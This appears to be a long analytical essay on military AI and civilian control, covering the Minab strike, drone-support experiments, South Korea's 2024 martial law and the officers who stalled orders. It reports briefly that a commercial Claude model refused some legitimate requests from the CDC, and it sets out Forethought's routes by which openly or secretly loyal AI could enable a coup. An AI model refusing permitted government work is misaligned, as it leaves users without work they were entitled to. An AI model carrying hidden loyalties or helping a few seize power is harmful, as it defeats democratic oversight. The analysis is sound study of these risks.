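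Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (November 2026) described the company's focus on civilian protection as preparation for a divided Washington. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for civilian protection features in AI tools, so they don't get them. He thinks checking the results of a strike matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

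All three of the critics' reasons for losing trust apply to Minab. Nobody has publicly answered for the deaths, the findings are secret, and commanders reportedly ignored warnings to save time, so a fall in confidence could come from any of these. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision, and Maven is decision-support software, so Minab is not a case of a machine acting alone. The main obstacle so far to the public finding out who was responsible is that officials have withheld the report, which they could also do after a strike planned on paper.

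### Did confidence fall after Minab?

No poll seems to have measured confidence in the US military shortly before and shortly after the strike. The closest is Gallup's annual series, which put confidence at 62% in June 2025 and 61% in June 2026, but neither poll included a question about Minab. The 2026 poll has a margin of error of four points. If the 2025 poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between them is √(4² + 4²), or nearly six points, so the figures are compatible with either a six-point fall or a small rise.

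Support for the war itself has done worse. O'Connor writes that it is plunging and that Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged the war probably contributed to their party's losses in November's elections. As after Abu Ghraib, Americans may be blaming the war or the president rather than the armed forces. They may also be blaming the military's suppliers. Confidence in large technology companies fell from 24% to 20% between the same two Gallup polls, though the question covers the whole industry and doesn't mention weapons.

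Gallup finished its interviews on 15 June 2026, a month before the senators' letter and before CNN reported that the standard review was missing. The reports that investigators blamed reliance on AI came in September. Those reports therefore could not have affected what most Americans thought of their military in June.

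## Does society lose its hold on war when fewer soldiers are at risk?

Voters can punish a government for a war even if they still admire the people who fight it, as some Americans may have done in the November 2026 elections. This risk gives leaders a reason to avoid unpopular wars. Critics of uncrewed and autonomous weapons fear that voters will stop paying attention once wars kill few of their country's soldiers.

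### From Kant to robots

Immanuel Kant set out the classic form of this argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He reasoned that if a war needs the citizens' consent, they will hesitate because they will have to fight in it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who treats the state as his property keeps his banquets and hunts during a war, so he can start one for trivial reasons.

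John Kaag and Sarah Kreps applied similar reasoning to drones. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) report in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that the two see public opposition to losing soldiers as one of the main ways citizens hold a government to account. A government that can fight without such losses may no longer need the public's permission in practice. Kaag and Kreps expected more autonomous drones to make killing even easier for Americans.

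Some writers accept this mechanism and welcome it. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argue that drones could make governments more willing to stop atrocities abroad, since voters are reluctant to risk soldiers' lives to do so. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun expect more small wars but fewer large ones. Whether weakening this restraint does harm therefore depends on which wars it had been preventing.

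Autonomy weakens society's hold on war in this way only if casualties lower public support, uncrewed weapons raise it, and leaders respond to the difference in support.

### Do casualties turn people against a war?

The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties rose, sharply at first and more slowly later. If each tenfold increase in casualties lowered support by 15 points, for example, the rise from 100 to 1,000 casualties would reduce support as much as the rise from 1,000 to 10,000. If this pattern holds, keeping soldiers out of danger would make the most difference in small wars, which might otherwise lose much of their support after a few hundred casualties.

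Later research found that public support for war depends on more than casualties. Walsh and Schulzke cite Burk's finding that American support for the intervention in Somalia had dropped before the 1993 battle that killed 18 American soldiers. Burk also found that Americans became more willing to fight in Lebanon after the bombing of the Marine barracks there. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler concluded that casualties do reduce support, but that people give more weight to whether a war is likely to succeed and whether it is justified.

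Wartime polls can't easily separate these explanations, because heavy casualties are often a sign that a war is going badly. Polls also reveal little about wars that never started, because if the fear of casualties kept a president from intervening, there are no casualty figures to compare with public opinion.

### Experiments with drones, aircraft and ground troops

Walsh and Schulzke addressed both problems by inventing attacks and varying the weapons. In one experiment, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults read a news story about a US plan to attack al-Qaeda camps in Yemen. The plan used drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, depending on the version, and readers of the drone version were told that no American personnel would be at risk. Participants rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack".

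Participants' odds of fully supporting the attack were 28% lower when it used ground troops instead of drones. If half of them fully supported the drone strike, for example, about 42% would fully support using ground troops. Participants expected more American casualties from ground troops, but the choice of weapon made no clear difference to their expectations of civilian deaths or success. This suggests that concern for soldiers explains the gap, although the stories had told participants that the drones were safe.

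The table summarises this experiment and three others from the book. The percentages in the last row are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| What participants judged | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on al-Qaeda camps | 1,000 representative adults, then 1,202 online volunteers | Odds of fullest support 28% lower for ground troops than for drones; 35% to 37% lower among the volunteers |
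| Pairs of attacks that differed in up to six ways | 1,000 representative adults | Ground troops less popular than drones, but civilian casualties and the chance of success mattered more |
| Attacks with four different purposes | More than 3,000 online volunteers | Approval 15 to 20 points lower for ground troops than for drones; about half that gap when the target was terrorists |
| Defence of a bridge in Iraq, with good or bad alternatives to an American attack | Online volunteers | Good alternatives cut the odds of support by about 49% for drones, 37% for crewed aircraft and 55% for ground troops |

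The purpose of an attack often mattered more than the weapon. Sending ground troops against terrorists was more popular than using drones for any of the other purposes (protecting oil shipping, stopping atrocities and helping an allied government against rebels). Between 20% and 40% of participants opposed even the drone attacks. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, compare the effect of using drones instead of ground troops to the difference between men's and women's support for force. They think this effect could tip a closely divided public but would rarely make an unpopular war popular.

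The bridge experiment tested whether people become careless about using force when their soldiers are safe. Good alternatives to an American attack reduced support for drones about as much as for ground troops. If safety made people careless, those who read about drones should have paid little attention to the alternatives. However, participants learned about the alternatives from a defence secretary who called his decision "difficult" when they were good and "easy" when they were bad, so some may have reacted to his doubts instead.

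It is less certain that success matters more than casualties. The experiment with pairs of attacks deliberately left out American casualties, so it compared the chance of success with the type of weapon. According to Lawfare, an earlier survey experiment included a raid that would cause about 25 American casualties, a drone strike that was unlikely to succeed and a drone strike that would kill civilians. The researcher reported in The American Prospect that a poor chance of success had a smaller effect than American casualties. Such rankings depend on the amounts compared, so a raid with two casualties might have changed the order.

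The basic finding about ground troops is also in doubt. FORRT's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt to replicate it in 2020 by McDonald and Walsh (Walsh also co-wrote the book). They found no difference between support for drone strikes and support for ground troops. Their paper's title refers to "information equivalence", the requirement that two versions of a scenario lead people to the same beliefs about everything except the feature under study. Someone who reads about paratroopers may imagine a longer war with bigger aims, and oppose that war rather than the risk to the soldiers. So drones may raise support modestly or not at all, and none of these experiments suggests that they make the public indifferent to war.

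### Do leaders respond?

A small change in public opinion could still have large effects if leaders are very sensitive to it. Leaders might also overestimate how much the public minds casualties, as several researchers believe American leaders do. The United States launched four drone strikes in Pakistan in 2007 and 119 in 2010. Walsh and Schulzke note that Barack Obama expanded the campaign after winning office on a promise to bring troops home from Iraq and Afghanistan, and that Congress offered little criticism or oversight. Congress would probably have objected more to 119 raids by ground troops in a country where the United States was not officially at war.

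Drones may therefore weaken restraint more through institutions than through public opinion. In 2011 the United States took part in an air campaign in Libya that included 145 drone strikes. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The Obama administration argued that the limit did not apply, partly because there were no American ground troops in Libya and little risk of American casualties. On that reading, making a war safer for soldiers can also let a president continue it past 60 days without Congress's approval.

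Pressures other than the risk to soldiers can restrain a drone campaign. The number of strikes in Pakistan fell to 48 in 2012, after the Obama administration tightened its rules to protect civilians in response to growing criticism in Pakistan. Some leaders can also win support for a war without keeping soldiers out of danger. More than 70% of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, although it involved a large ground force.

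The idea that safer weapons make war more likely has become common in military writing. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, warns that killing by machines lowers the threshold for using force. It cites a paper by Maciej Zając (2025) in support, but that paper's subtitle describes it as "rejecting" the argument.

### How much of this tie was left?

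Kant assumed that citizens would expect to fight in their own wars, and he wanted states to abolish standing armies over time. Most people in countries with professional armies do not expect to fight. The United States, for example, ended conscription in 1973. The restraint Kant described was therefore weak in many democracies long before they had armed drones.

Air power further weakened society's hold on war. In 1999 NATO fought over Kosovo without ground troops, hoping to lose nobody. In the experiments with representative samples, Americans did not distinguish significantly between drones and crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke attribute this to decades in which American pilots faced enemies with little ability to shoot them down.

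Public reactions to drones and crewed aircraft may differ more when an enemy can shoot back. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* reports a survey of 259 American online volunteers that found significant differences in approval between the two, on questions about sending forces into a potentially hostile area and responding to a shootdown. In 1995 the American pilot Scott O'Grady evaded capture for six days after his aircraft went down over Bosnia, and his rescue became a major media event. The loss of a Predator there later that summer attracted much less attention.

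Making aircraft more autonomous should do little to loosen society's hold on war through reduced risk to soldiers. Walsh and Schulzke point out that drone crews are already far from the battlefield, so more autonomy can't protect them. Ground robots could matter more, because soldiers on the ground still face the most danger. If robots could take and hold territory by themselves, a government could attempt an invasion with losses closer to those of an air campaign.

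Robots would not remove the other burdens of war that Kant described. Someone has to pay for the robots, although a government can borrow to postpone the bill until after the next election. Gartzke's work suggests that an enemy that cannot reach the soldiers may attack cities instead. Citizens might then have more reason to hesitate about going to war than those whose professional army fights far away, but only if they expected the retaliation before the war began.

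### Ukraine and the need for soldiers

Much of this argument assumes that robots replace soldiers. Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2024. In April of that year, it also lowered the minimum age for compulsory mobilisation from 27 to 25. Ukraine therefore still needed more people to fight while it was rapidly expanding its use of drones.

Drones may still have saved many Ukrainian soldiers, since Ukraine might have needed to call up even more people without them. A robot that carries ammunition to a trench spares a driver the trip, but the commander may then send the driver to hold another trench. The army can defend more ground, but just as many soldiers are at risk. Counting robot missions doesn't show whether the robots replaced soldiers in danger or helped the army defend more ground. To find out, a researcher would also need to know how many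 soldiers each unit had in danger before and after it received the robots.

The war in Ukraine is a poor test of democratic restraint. Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, while Kant's argument concerns wars that a government could choose not to fight. Russia chose this war, but its citizens had little opportunity to withhold consent, and its government has kept fighting despite very heavy casualties.

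### Recruitment and shared sacrifice

If armies replace soldiers with machines, fewer families will have someone in uniform. The burden of war already falls unevenly. Walsh and Schulzke cite research by Kriner and Shen, who found that American communities that suffered disproportionate losses in past wars were less willing to support new ones. A smaller army could reduce deaths and still leave most communities with no direct experience of the harm war does.

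Autonomy could help or hurt recruitment. Safer jobs may attract people who would never have joined the infantry, but others join for the danger and comradeship that those jobs lack. Software could also make officers more willing to stay by reducing their paperwork. SCSP's *How AI Will Transform the Army Workforce* says that US Army company commanders work more than 12 hours a day and recommends using AI for their routine administration.

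### Esteem for people who fight from a distance

*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* describes military service as an exchange. Soldiers accept "unlimited liability", meaning that their work may require them to die. In return, society gives them esteem, trust and considerable freedom to run their own profession. An operator who works far from the battlefield and goes home after each shift doesn't obviously accept the same liability.

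In 2013 the Pentagon announced a medal for drone operators and others who had affected combat from a distance, and ranked it above the Bronze Star. Veterans' groups and members of Congress objected to placing it above medals that soldiers earn in danger, and the Pentagon dropped the medal two months later. The protest was mainly about the medal's rank, so it doesn't show that people think remote operators deserve no honour. The wider public may also care less about such distinctions than veterans do.

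The Australian article is optimistic. It notes that drone operators and cyber specialists have already joined the profession, though they don't fit its "mud-and-blood" image. It suggests that courage could come to include taking moral risks, such as challenging an AI recommendation under pressure. People in the army could reasonably respect this kind of courage. Civilians may find it harder to appreciate, because they can see that a soldier has lost a leg but will rarely hear about an officer who rejected a target.

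### What officers know that others don't

The military's freedom to run its own affairs also rests on its claim to expertise. A government listens to generals because they know things about war that ministers do not. If software can do much of an officer's work, that claim may weaken.

SCSP, the nonprofit that worked with Gallup on its AI poll, estimated the share of work in 131 US Army officer specialties that current AI could strongly affect. It matched each specialty to similar civilian jobs in a government database of work activities. In the table, "exposed" work is work that AI could change, not necessarily work it could take over.

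| Officer specialty | Share of daily work exposed to AI |
|---|---|
| Family doctor | 64% |
| Lawyer | about 50% |
| Intelligence officer | about 47% |
| Logistician | about 45% |
| Field artillery officer | 33% |
| Infantry officer | 25% |

The specialties most exposed to AI have close civilian counterparts, while the infantry, whose work is hardest to find outside an army, is the least exposed. Based on these figures, AI changes the work of the army's doctors and lawyers more than it threatens the army's claim to special expertise.

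But SCSP estimates that exposure rises in wartime, to 33% for infantry officers and 40% for artillery officers. Gathering information and identifying objects become much more important in combat, and the tasks are often simpler. This would bring AI into the work that most distinguishes officers from civilians. The wartime figures come from only eight infantry and two artillery officers, whom the researchers recruited on LinkedIn, and SCSP calls the results a hypothesis.

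If the estimates are roughly right, the effect on civil-military relations depends on who besides the generals has the planning software. A minister who had it could check a general's advice or ask for options the general had left out. This might strengthen civilian control, but it might also tempt the minister to overrule a general's sound objection because the software's output didn't show the problem.

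According to the Australian article, officers should keep their authority by learning to question software as well as use it. Its example is Australian gunners, who calculate firing data by computer but independently check the result by hand before they fire. Such expertise requires practice, as the studies of skill loss suggest, and few civilians would have it.

### AI in the decision to go to war

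Citizens who still care about a war can restrain their government only if they can judge its reasons for fighting. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce 13 studies of how AI could affect those reasons. They suggest that automated defences could start a war by themselves, for example if two states' underwater drones misread each other. More often, they expect, software would predict a rival's actions or the results of an attack, and leaders would still decide.

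Erskine and Miller call the direct use of AI in decisions about whether to go to war "imminent and inevitable", but they admit that their proposal remains speculative. Their best evidence is that intelligence agencies already use AI for analysis that eventually reaches leaders. That makes some influence very likely, but it doesn't show that leaders will defer to a program when they make these decisions.

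A state that goes to war has to justify itself to other states and to its own citizens. One concern about public deliberation is that a government may be unable to do this if it relied on software to make the decision. Suppose it tells parliament that its software puts the chance of an attack within a week at 80%. Members could ask to see the intelligence behind the figure, but officials might be unable to explain why it produced 80% rather than 30%. If the officials refused to answer on grounds of secrecy, members could not tell whether the officials were protecting a source or didn't know the answer.

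The public may not learn that military decision-support software exists. Mitja Sienknecht, cited by Erskine and Miller, argues that these systems escape public debate because they are less visible than autonomous weapons. Many also have civilian uses, which makes them harder to scrutinise during development. International talks have also concentrated on weapons, though a non-binding document that 61 states supported in 2024 lists a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI.

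In one of the 13 studies, Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis argue that reliance on AI could gradually make a state worse at learning from criticism. Protest and censure influence a government partly because officials remember them and judge later cases differently. A program trained on old data might keep recommending actions the public had already condemned, unless someone changed the program.

Governments have misled the public about wars, and misjudged those wars, without using AI. Britain joined the invasion of Iraq in 2003 with the support of more than half the public in some polls, and an official inquiry later reassessed the government's case for war. Such inquiries depend on records of who knew what and who argued for what. Sarah Logan warns that AI may replace some of this documented decision-making with uncertainty. She proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal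 law so that investigators can assign responsibility even when the records are incomplete. Sienknecht suggests an oversight body whose members would accept responsibility for AI-informed decisions.

Software could also leave a better record than a meeting does, if the government kept that record. Investigators would need the exact version of the program, its input data, the questions officials asked and every output, including those officials ignored. Parliament would need much of the same material before voting on whether to go to war.

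## What happens when machines replace soldiers who could refuse orders?

A parliament can vote against a war, but the vote restrains a government only if the armed forces respect it. They have most of the country's weapons and could remove both the parliament and the government. Scholars have developed theories of civilian control to explain why they usually don't.

### Two theories of obedience

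Samuel Huntington argued for military professionalism in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Officers have their own expertise, he reasoned, so politicians should leave the fighting to them, and officers should leave politics and strategy to the politicians. Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, contrasts this with the view of Morris Janowitz, who argued in 1960 that military decisions were political anyway. Janowitz wanted soldiers and civilians to make them together, and feared that an army cut off from society might put its own needs first.

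Peter Feaver's later theory treats the government as an employer that can't fully observe the work it hires the armed forces to do. Economists call the employer the principal and the party it hires the agent. Officers may "shirk", which for Feaver includes dragging out preparations for an operation they dislike, even if they work all night. A general deciding whether to shirk weighs what he gains against the chance that the government will notice and punish him. If getting his way is worth 10 points to him and punishment would take away 40, he benefits on average only while the chance of punishment is below 25%.

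Autonomy may move Feaver's problem up the hierarchy even as it seems to solve it lower down, where a machine that follows its instructions has nothing to gain by shirking. In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Risa Brooks expects AI to widen the gap between what officers and civilians know, which creates new chances to shirk. A minister who asks why the generals prefer one plan may hear that the software ranked it first, and may have no way to tell whether the generals set up the software to favour it.

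Shirking is sometimes justified, as when an officer stalls after a president orders him to attack parliament. A machine that always obeyed would carry out that order as readily as a lawful one.

### Six hours in Seoul

No known coup attempt has relied on autonomous weapons, so the evidence about refusal comes from cases in which people could still refuse. South Korea is a recent, well-documented example.

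President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. He sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which was controlled by the opposition and could end martial law by a vote. The Constitutional Court later found that he had told the army's special forces and others to "break down the door and pull out those inside", according to Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Police blocked the entrances, so some lawmakers climbed the fences. At about one in the morning, 190 lawmakers, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The episode lasted six hours, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025).

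*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names officers and officials who did not carry out their orders, or carried out only some of them.

| Who | Order or request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang | Let the helicopters fly through Seoul's airspace | Refused three times because he got no clear answer about their purpose |
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Bring lawmakers out of the Assembly | Told his troops not to cross the bridge that leads to it |
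| Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki | Drag out lawmakers and disperse citizens | Responded passively |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other legal officers | Search the election commission and seize its servers | Objected that this would violate the constitution |
| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young | Help form a joint police and military control room | Advised that the order was illegal; her corps sent no troops, but others did |
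| Cho Ji-ho, head of the police | Send police to the Assembly and arrest lawmakers | Sent the police but did not help with the arrests |

Colonel Kim's refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. They landed at 23:40, leaving the troops 82 minutes before the vote. Without the delay, they would have had about two hours. The German research institute GIGA also says slow mobilisation helped the lawmakers.

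Few of these people openly defied the president. Most delayed, objected or did part of the job, which in Feaver's terms is shirking. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* describes soldiers and police who carried out illegal orders half-heartedly and some who actively resisted. The Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police.

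Some of the testimony should be treated with caution, because those who took part have a reason to remember resisting. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said three days later that he had defied an order to drag out the lawmakers because it was clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). But one of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak had phoned him shortly before one o'clock and passed the order on, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. A lawmaker credited passive resistance by the troops at the election commission with keeping the servers in the building, The Korea Times (2024) reported. But the Constitutional Court found that troops there had controlled access, taken the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system.

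The lack of bloodshed also had other causes. The court that sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection in February 2026 noted that the plan was not very sophisticated. It also took into account efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. The Seoul High Court will rule on Yoon's appeal on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

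The same affair also involved drones. On 4 December 2026, an appeal court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison for ordering a military unit to fly drones into North Korea before he declared martial law. He hoped to provoke an attack that would give him a pretext, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). People operated the drones, so software didn't replace anyone who would have refused. But no pilot had to risk their life over North Korea, and one who did would have had more reason to ask what the flight was for.

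### How many people a coup needs

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Its argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Mature democracies rarely experience military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If robots and drones fully replaced soldiers, whoever commanded them would not need to persuade anybody.

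Forethought describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Machines could be openly loyal to a leader, for example because their designers never settled whether the law or the head of state came first. They could be secretly loyal to someone who had influenced their development. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene.

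All of this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in those fields. The first two routes also assume that governments or armed forces use it widely. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that AI was then far from this. AI has advanced a great deal since, but no army has demonstrated robots that can occupy a parliament without human help.

This change is already visible on a smaller scale. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, gives the example of "loyal wingman" programmes, in which one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones. Human wingmen could have questioned, delayed or refused an order. Torges calls this independence a safety valve because it can stop a bad order from spreading through the whole force. He thinks the danger grows as fewer people control a decisive share of the force, well before the whole force is automated.

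The more people an order depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose a president needs the cooperation of twenty commanders, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If obedient machines replace seventeen of them, the chance that the remaining three comply is 0.9³, or about 73%.

Real refusals are correlated because commanders receive the same order and have similar training, so whatever makes one doubt it may make the others doubt it too. Amnesty International attributes the refusals in South Korea to decades of holding people accountable for past abuses, an influence that many officers shared. Pressure to obey can also reach everyone at once, as when Yoon's defence minister told all the military commanders that failure to obey would count as insubordination, according to Asia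 Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Commands Martial Law*. Officers also watch one another, since refusing is safer when others refuse too.

Suppose the order looks lawful half the time and unlawful the other half. If each commander has a 2% chance of refusing when it looks lawful and an 18% chance when it looks unlawful, the average chance of refusal is still 10%.

| How refusals are related | All twenty comply | All three comply |
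|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 73% |
| Partly linked, because all see the same order | 34% | 75% |
| Completely linked, so that all refuse or none does | 90% | 90% |

Removing seventeen commanders makes full compliance six times as likely in the first row, about twice as likely in the second and no more likely in the third. Assuming independence therefore overstates both the protection twenty people provide and the protection lost to automation.

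The calculation also assumes that a single refusal stops the coup. If the president could manage with any fifteen of the twenty, independent refusals would stop him only about 1% of the time. A refusal matters more when nobody can work around it. When one South Korean army corps stayed out, others sent troops, but the helicopters could not cross Seoul without Colonel Kim's permission.

A leader can also lower the chance of refusal without machines, by choosing commanders who are likely to obey. Rosa Brooks writes that President Trump dismissed many senior officers in 2025 and replaced several with people he considered more loyal to his agenda. She thinks this taught the remaining officers that displeasing him could end their careers.

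If twenty units run copies of the same program and receive the same order, they will probably all accept it or all reject it, so they offer little more protection than one unit against orders that should be refused. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

### Should an officer ever resist a lawful order?

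Losing the chance that a soldier will refuse an order is harmful only if the soldier would have been right to refuse. In a 2025 debate in Lawfare, Jason Smith, who teaches at the National War College, and Graham Parsons, a philosopher, both accepted that soldiers may refuse some plainly illegal orders but disagreed about lawful ones.

Parsons (2025), in *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too*, uses South Korea as his test case. The president there can declare martial law in certain circumstances, and an ordinary soldier could not have known on the night of the declaration that Yoon had not met the requirements. Parsons thinks the soldiers may therefore have had a legal duty to continue the attack, but that they had a stronger duty to refuse, because an army that removes a president's opponents has taken a side in politics. He would allow only passive refusal by people willing to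 accept punishment, so that it doesn't grow into a coup by the officers.

Smith (2025), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination*, warns against letting officers refuse lawful orders they think threaten society. He argues that officers aren't trained to settle constitutional questions, which is the job of courts and elected politicians, and that the army could split into factions if each officer made that judgment. He cites Turkey, Egypt and Thailand, where officers who seized power claimed to be protecting the country. He also regards stalling as a punishable offence.

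Parsons says his critics would have to tell the South Korean soldiers to attack. That doesn't quite follow, because Smith considers an order to launch a coup illegal and could put Yoon's order in that category. Many of the officers stalled, which is awkward for both Smith and Parsons. Smith calls stalling an offence, and someone who stalls quietly is usually trying to avoid the punishment that Parsons thinks he should accept.

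| Order | Smith | Parsons | Effect of replacing soldiers with obedient machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful but unpopular with officers, such as withdrawing from a war | Obey | Obey | Strengthens civilian control |
| Apparently lawful, but turns the army on the president's opponents | Obey, unless the order is plainly illegal after all | Refuse | Good for Smith, bad for Parsons |
| Plainly illegal, such as shooting peaceful protesters | Refuse | Refuse | Removes a safeguard |

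Whether a country would benefit from replacing soldiers with obedient machines depends on whether it has more to fear from soldiers refusing lawful orders or obeying unlawful ones. In the United States, Rosa Brooks finds that officers' resistance to civilian leaders since 2001 has stayed within constitutional norms, and that senior officers accepted defeat over the withdrawal from Afghanistan. If she is right, perfectly obedient machines would do little to improve civilian control there. Thailand, where the army took power in 2006 and again in 2014, might gain more from them, provided that the government rather than the generals controlled the machines.

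### Machines that refuse

Defenders of automation can reply that soldiers are an unreliable safeguard because they often obey unlawful orders. In March 1968, American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people in the Vietnamese village of My Lai, most of them old men, women and children. A helicopter crew under Hugh Thompson landed several times to try to stop them. Weeks after his impeachment, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol used presidential security forces to resist arrest, and enough of the guards complied for him to do so. The Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence for this, according to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026).

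A machine might do better if its designers gave it legal limits. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a drone above a future My Lai in Thompson's place. As a tool, it would only relay pictures. As a coach, it would tell the soldiers that the people in front of them seemed to be civilians and recommend holding fire. As an enforcer, it would leave them no choice, for instance by threatening to shoot. A milder form of pressure would be to record that the commander ignored the warning and report it to a higher headquarters. Probasco and Jang wrote that no such drone was possible yet, and they don't argue for giving AI this authority. They want commanders to consider how much freedom such a drone would leave the soldiers.

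A report to headquarters would help against a lieutenant who had lost control of himself, but headquarters may also be at fault. The US Army tried to cover up My Lai, and in a coup the order might come from the top. In such cases, the report would need to reach a court or a parliament without passing through the chain of command, and it would need to arrive within hours to stop anything.

Deciding what the machine should refuse is also hard. A rule to obey only lawful orders might not have stopped an attack on the South Korean Assembly, because Yoon had issued a formal decree and the courts took months to rule on it. Forethought adds that leaders could use AI to write legal justifications that other AI would accept. A simple rule, such as never entering parliament without the speaker's consent, would be harder to argue around. But it could keep soldiers out during a terrorist attack if nobody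 could reach the speaker. An emergency override would give control of the machines to whoever controlled the override.

Some human refusals would be easier to program than others. Colonel Kim withheld permission because nobody explained the flight clearly, and software could be programmed to do the same. But it might accept a false explanation that a suspicious colonel would question. Colonel Cho's decision at the bridge would be harder to reproduce because he had received a clear order and judged it wrong.

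The largest obstacle may be that such limits would restrain the people who have to approve them. Torges compares military AI with nuclear weapons, which also put enormous force under the control of a few people. Nuclear states check that orders are genuine, divide their forces so that one failure can't affect all of them, and sometimes require more than one person to approve a launch. He expects commanders to welcome the first two protections for their AI, since these keep outsiders from taking control. Commanders have much less reason to accept a second approver, or machines that can refuse their orders.

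### Coercion without soldiers

Rosa Brooks thinks even a perfect solution to these problems would leave democracy exposed. Research on civilian control assumes that the armed forces are the main institution able to coerce a whole society. She argues that this is no longer true, because officials, companies and even individuals can now coerce a society through cyberattacks, disinformation or control of money and data.

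Brooks's main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led in early 2025. A small team gained access to the US government's payroll, personnel and data systems. Within weeks, it put thousands of employees on leave and froze or cancelled billions of dollars in spending. She calls this coercion "without a shot fired". Supporters would describe it as an elected president managing his own administration, and many lawsuits were still pending when she wrote. Either way, a few people did quickly what once needed the cooperation of many clerks and managers, any of whom could have objected.

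Her argument extends the concern about obedient machines beyond armed robots. A rule that kept those robots out of parliament would not stop an official from cutting off lawmakers' pay, phones or bank accounts. But the South Korean case suggests that control of soldiers still matters. Yoon wanted the election commission's computers as well as the Assembly, and he sent soldiers to both, some of them by helicopter. Research that covered only networks and money would overlook this use of troops.

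### People who keep the machines running

Autonomous forces would still depend on people who might refuse to repair the drones, load their weapons, update their software or supply their fuel and communications. Contractors already maintain some American weapons systems. A president who had replaced the infantry might therefore still need mechanics and engineers to cooperate. Forethought expects that AI could eventually do much of this work too, which would make labor strikes less effective, but that would require the same far more advanced machines as the coup itself.

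Mechanics who refuse to maintain military drones are a better safeguard against a ruler who has to hold power for months than against one who needs to control a building for two hours. Martial law in South Korea lasted about six hours. If the army had relied on drones that night, those already armed and charged could have kept flying until morning even if the mechanics had stayed at home.

A company that runs a network could act much faster. The US military uses Starlink, Musk's satellite service, for army command systems and other purposes. Brooks writes that Musk declined to provide service in Crimea, which prevented Ukrainian forces from using Starlink for a planned attack on a Russian-controlled target. Other suppliers set limits beforehand. Ford's *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected uses of its AI for mass surveillance or fully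 autonomous weapons. Suppliers could use this power against a president staging a coup, but also against a lawful government at war.

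## Who controls military AI supplied by private companies?

Starlink can cut an army off mid-operation because the company runs the network, but Anthropic could not do this with the copies of Claude that the US military used in 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputed that the company cannot change or shut down a model once the military has it, or see what officers ask it. Anthropic's influence comes before delivery, from how it trains the model and what it makes the buyer promise.

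### Shells and software

A software supplier has several ways to influence what its product does, unlike a shell maker, which can refuse the next order but has no influence over the shells it has already delivered.

| Means of influence | What Anthropic could do with Claude Gov, its model for national security users |
|---|---|
| Training | Shape how the model answers and what it refuses, before delivery |
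| Updates | Train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before use |
| Terms of use | Ban certain uses by contract, with no technical means of enforcing the ban |
| Withholding service | Refuse to supply the next model, but not switch off the current one |

The way a company trains a model can obstruct a government's work even when nobody at the company intends it. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice.

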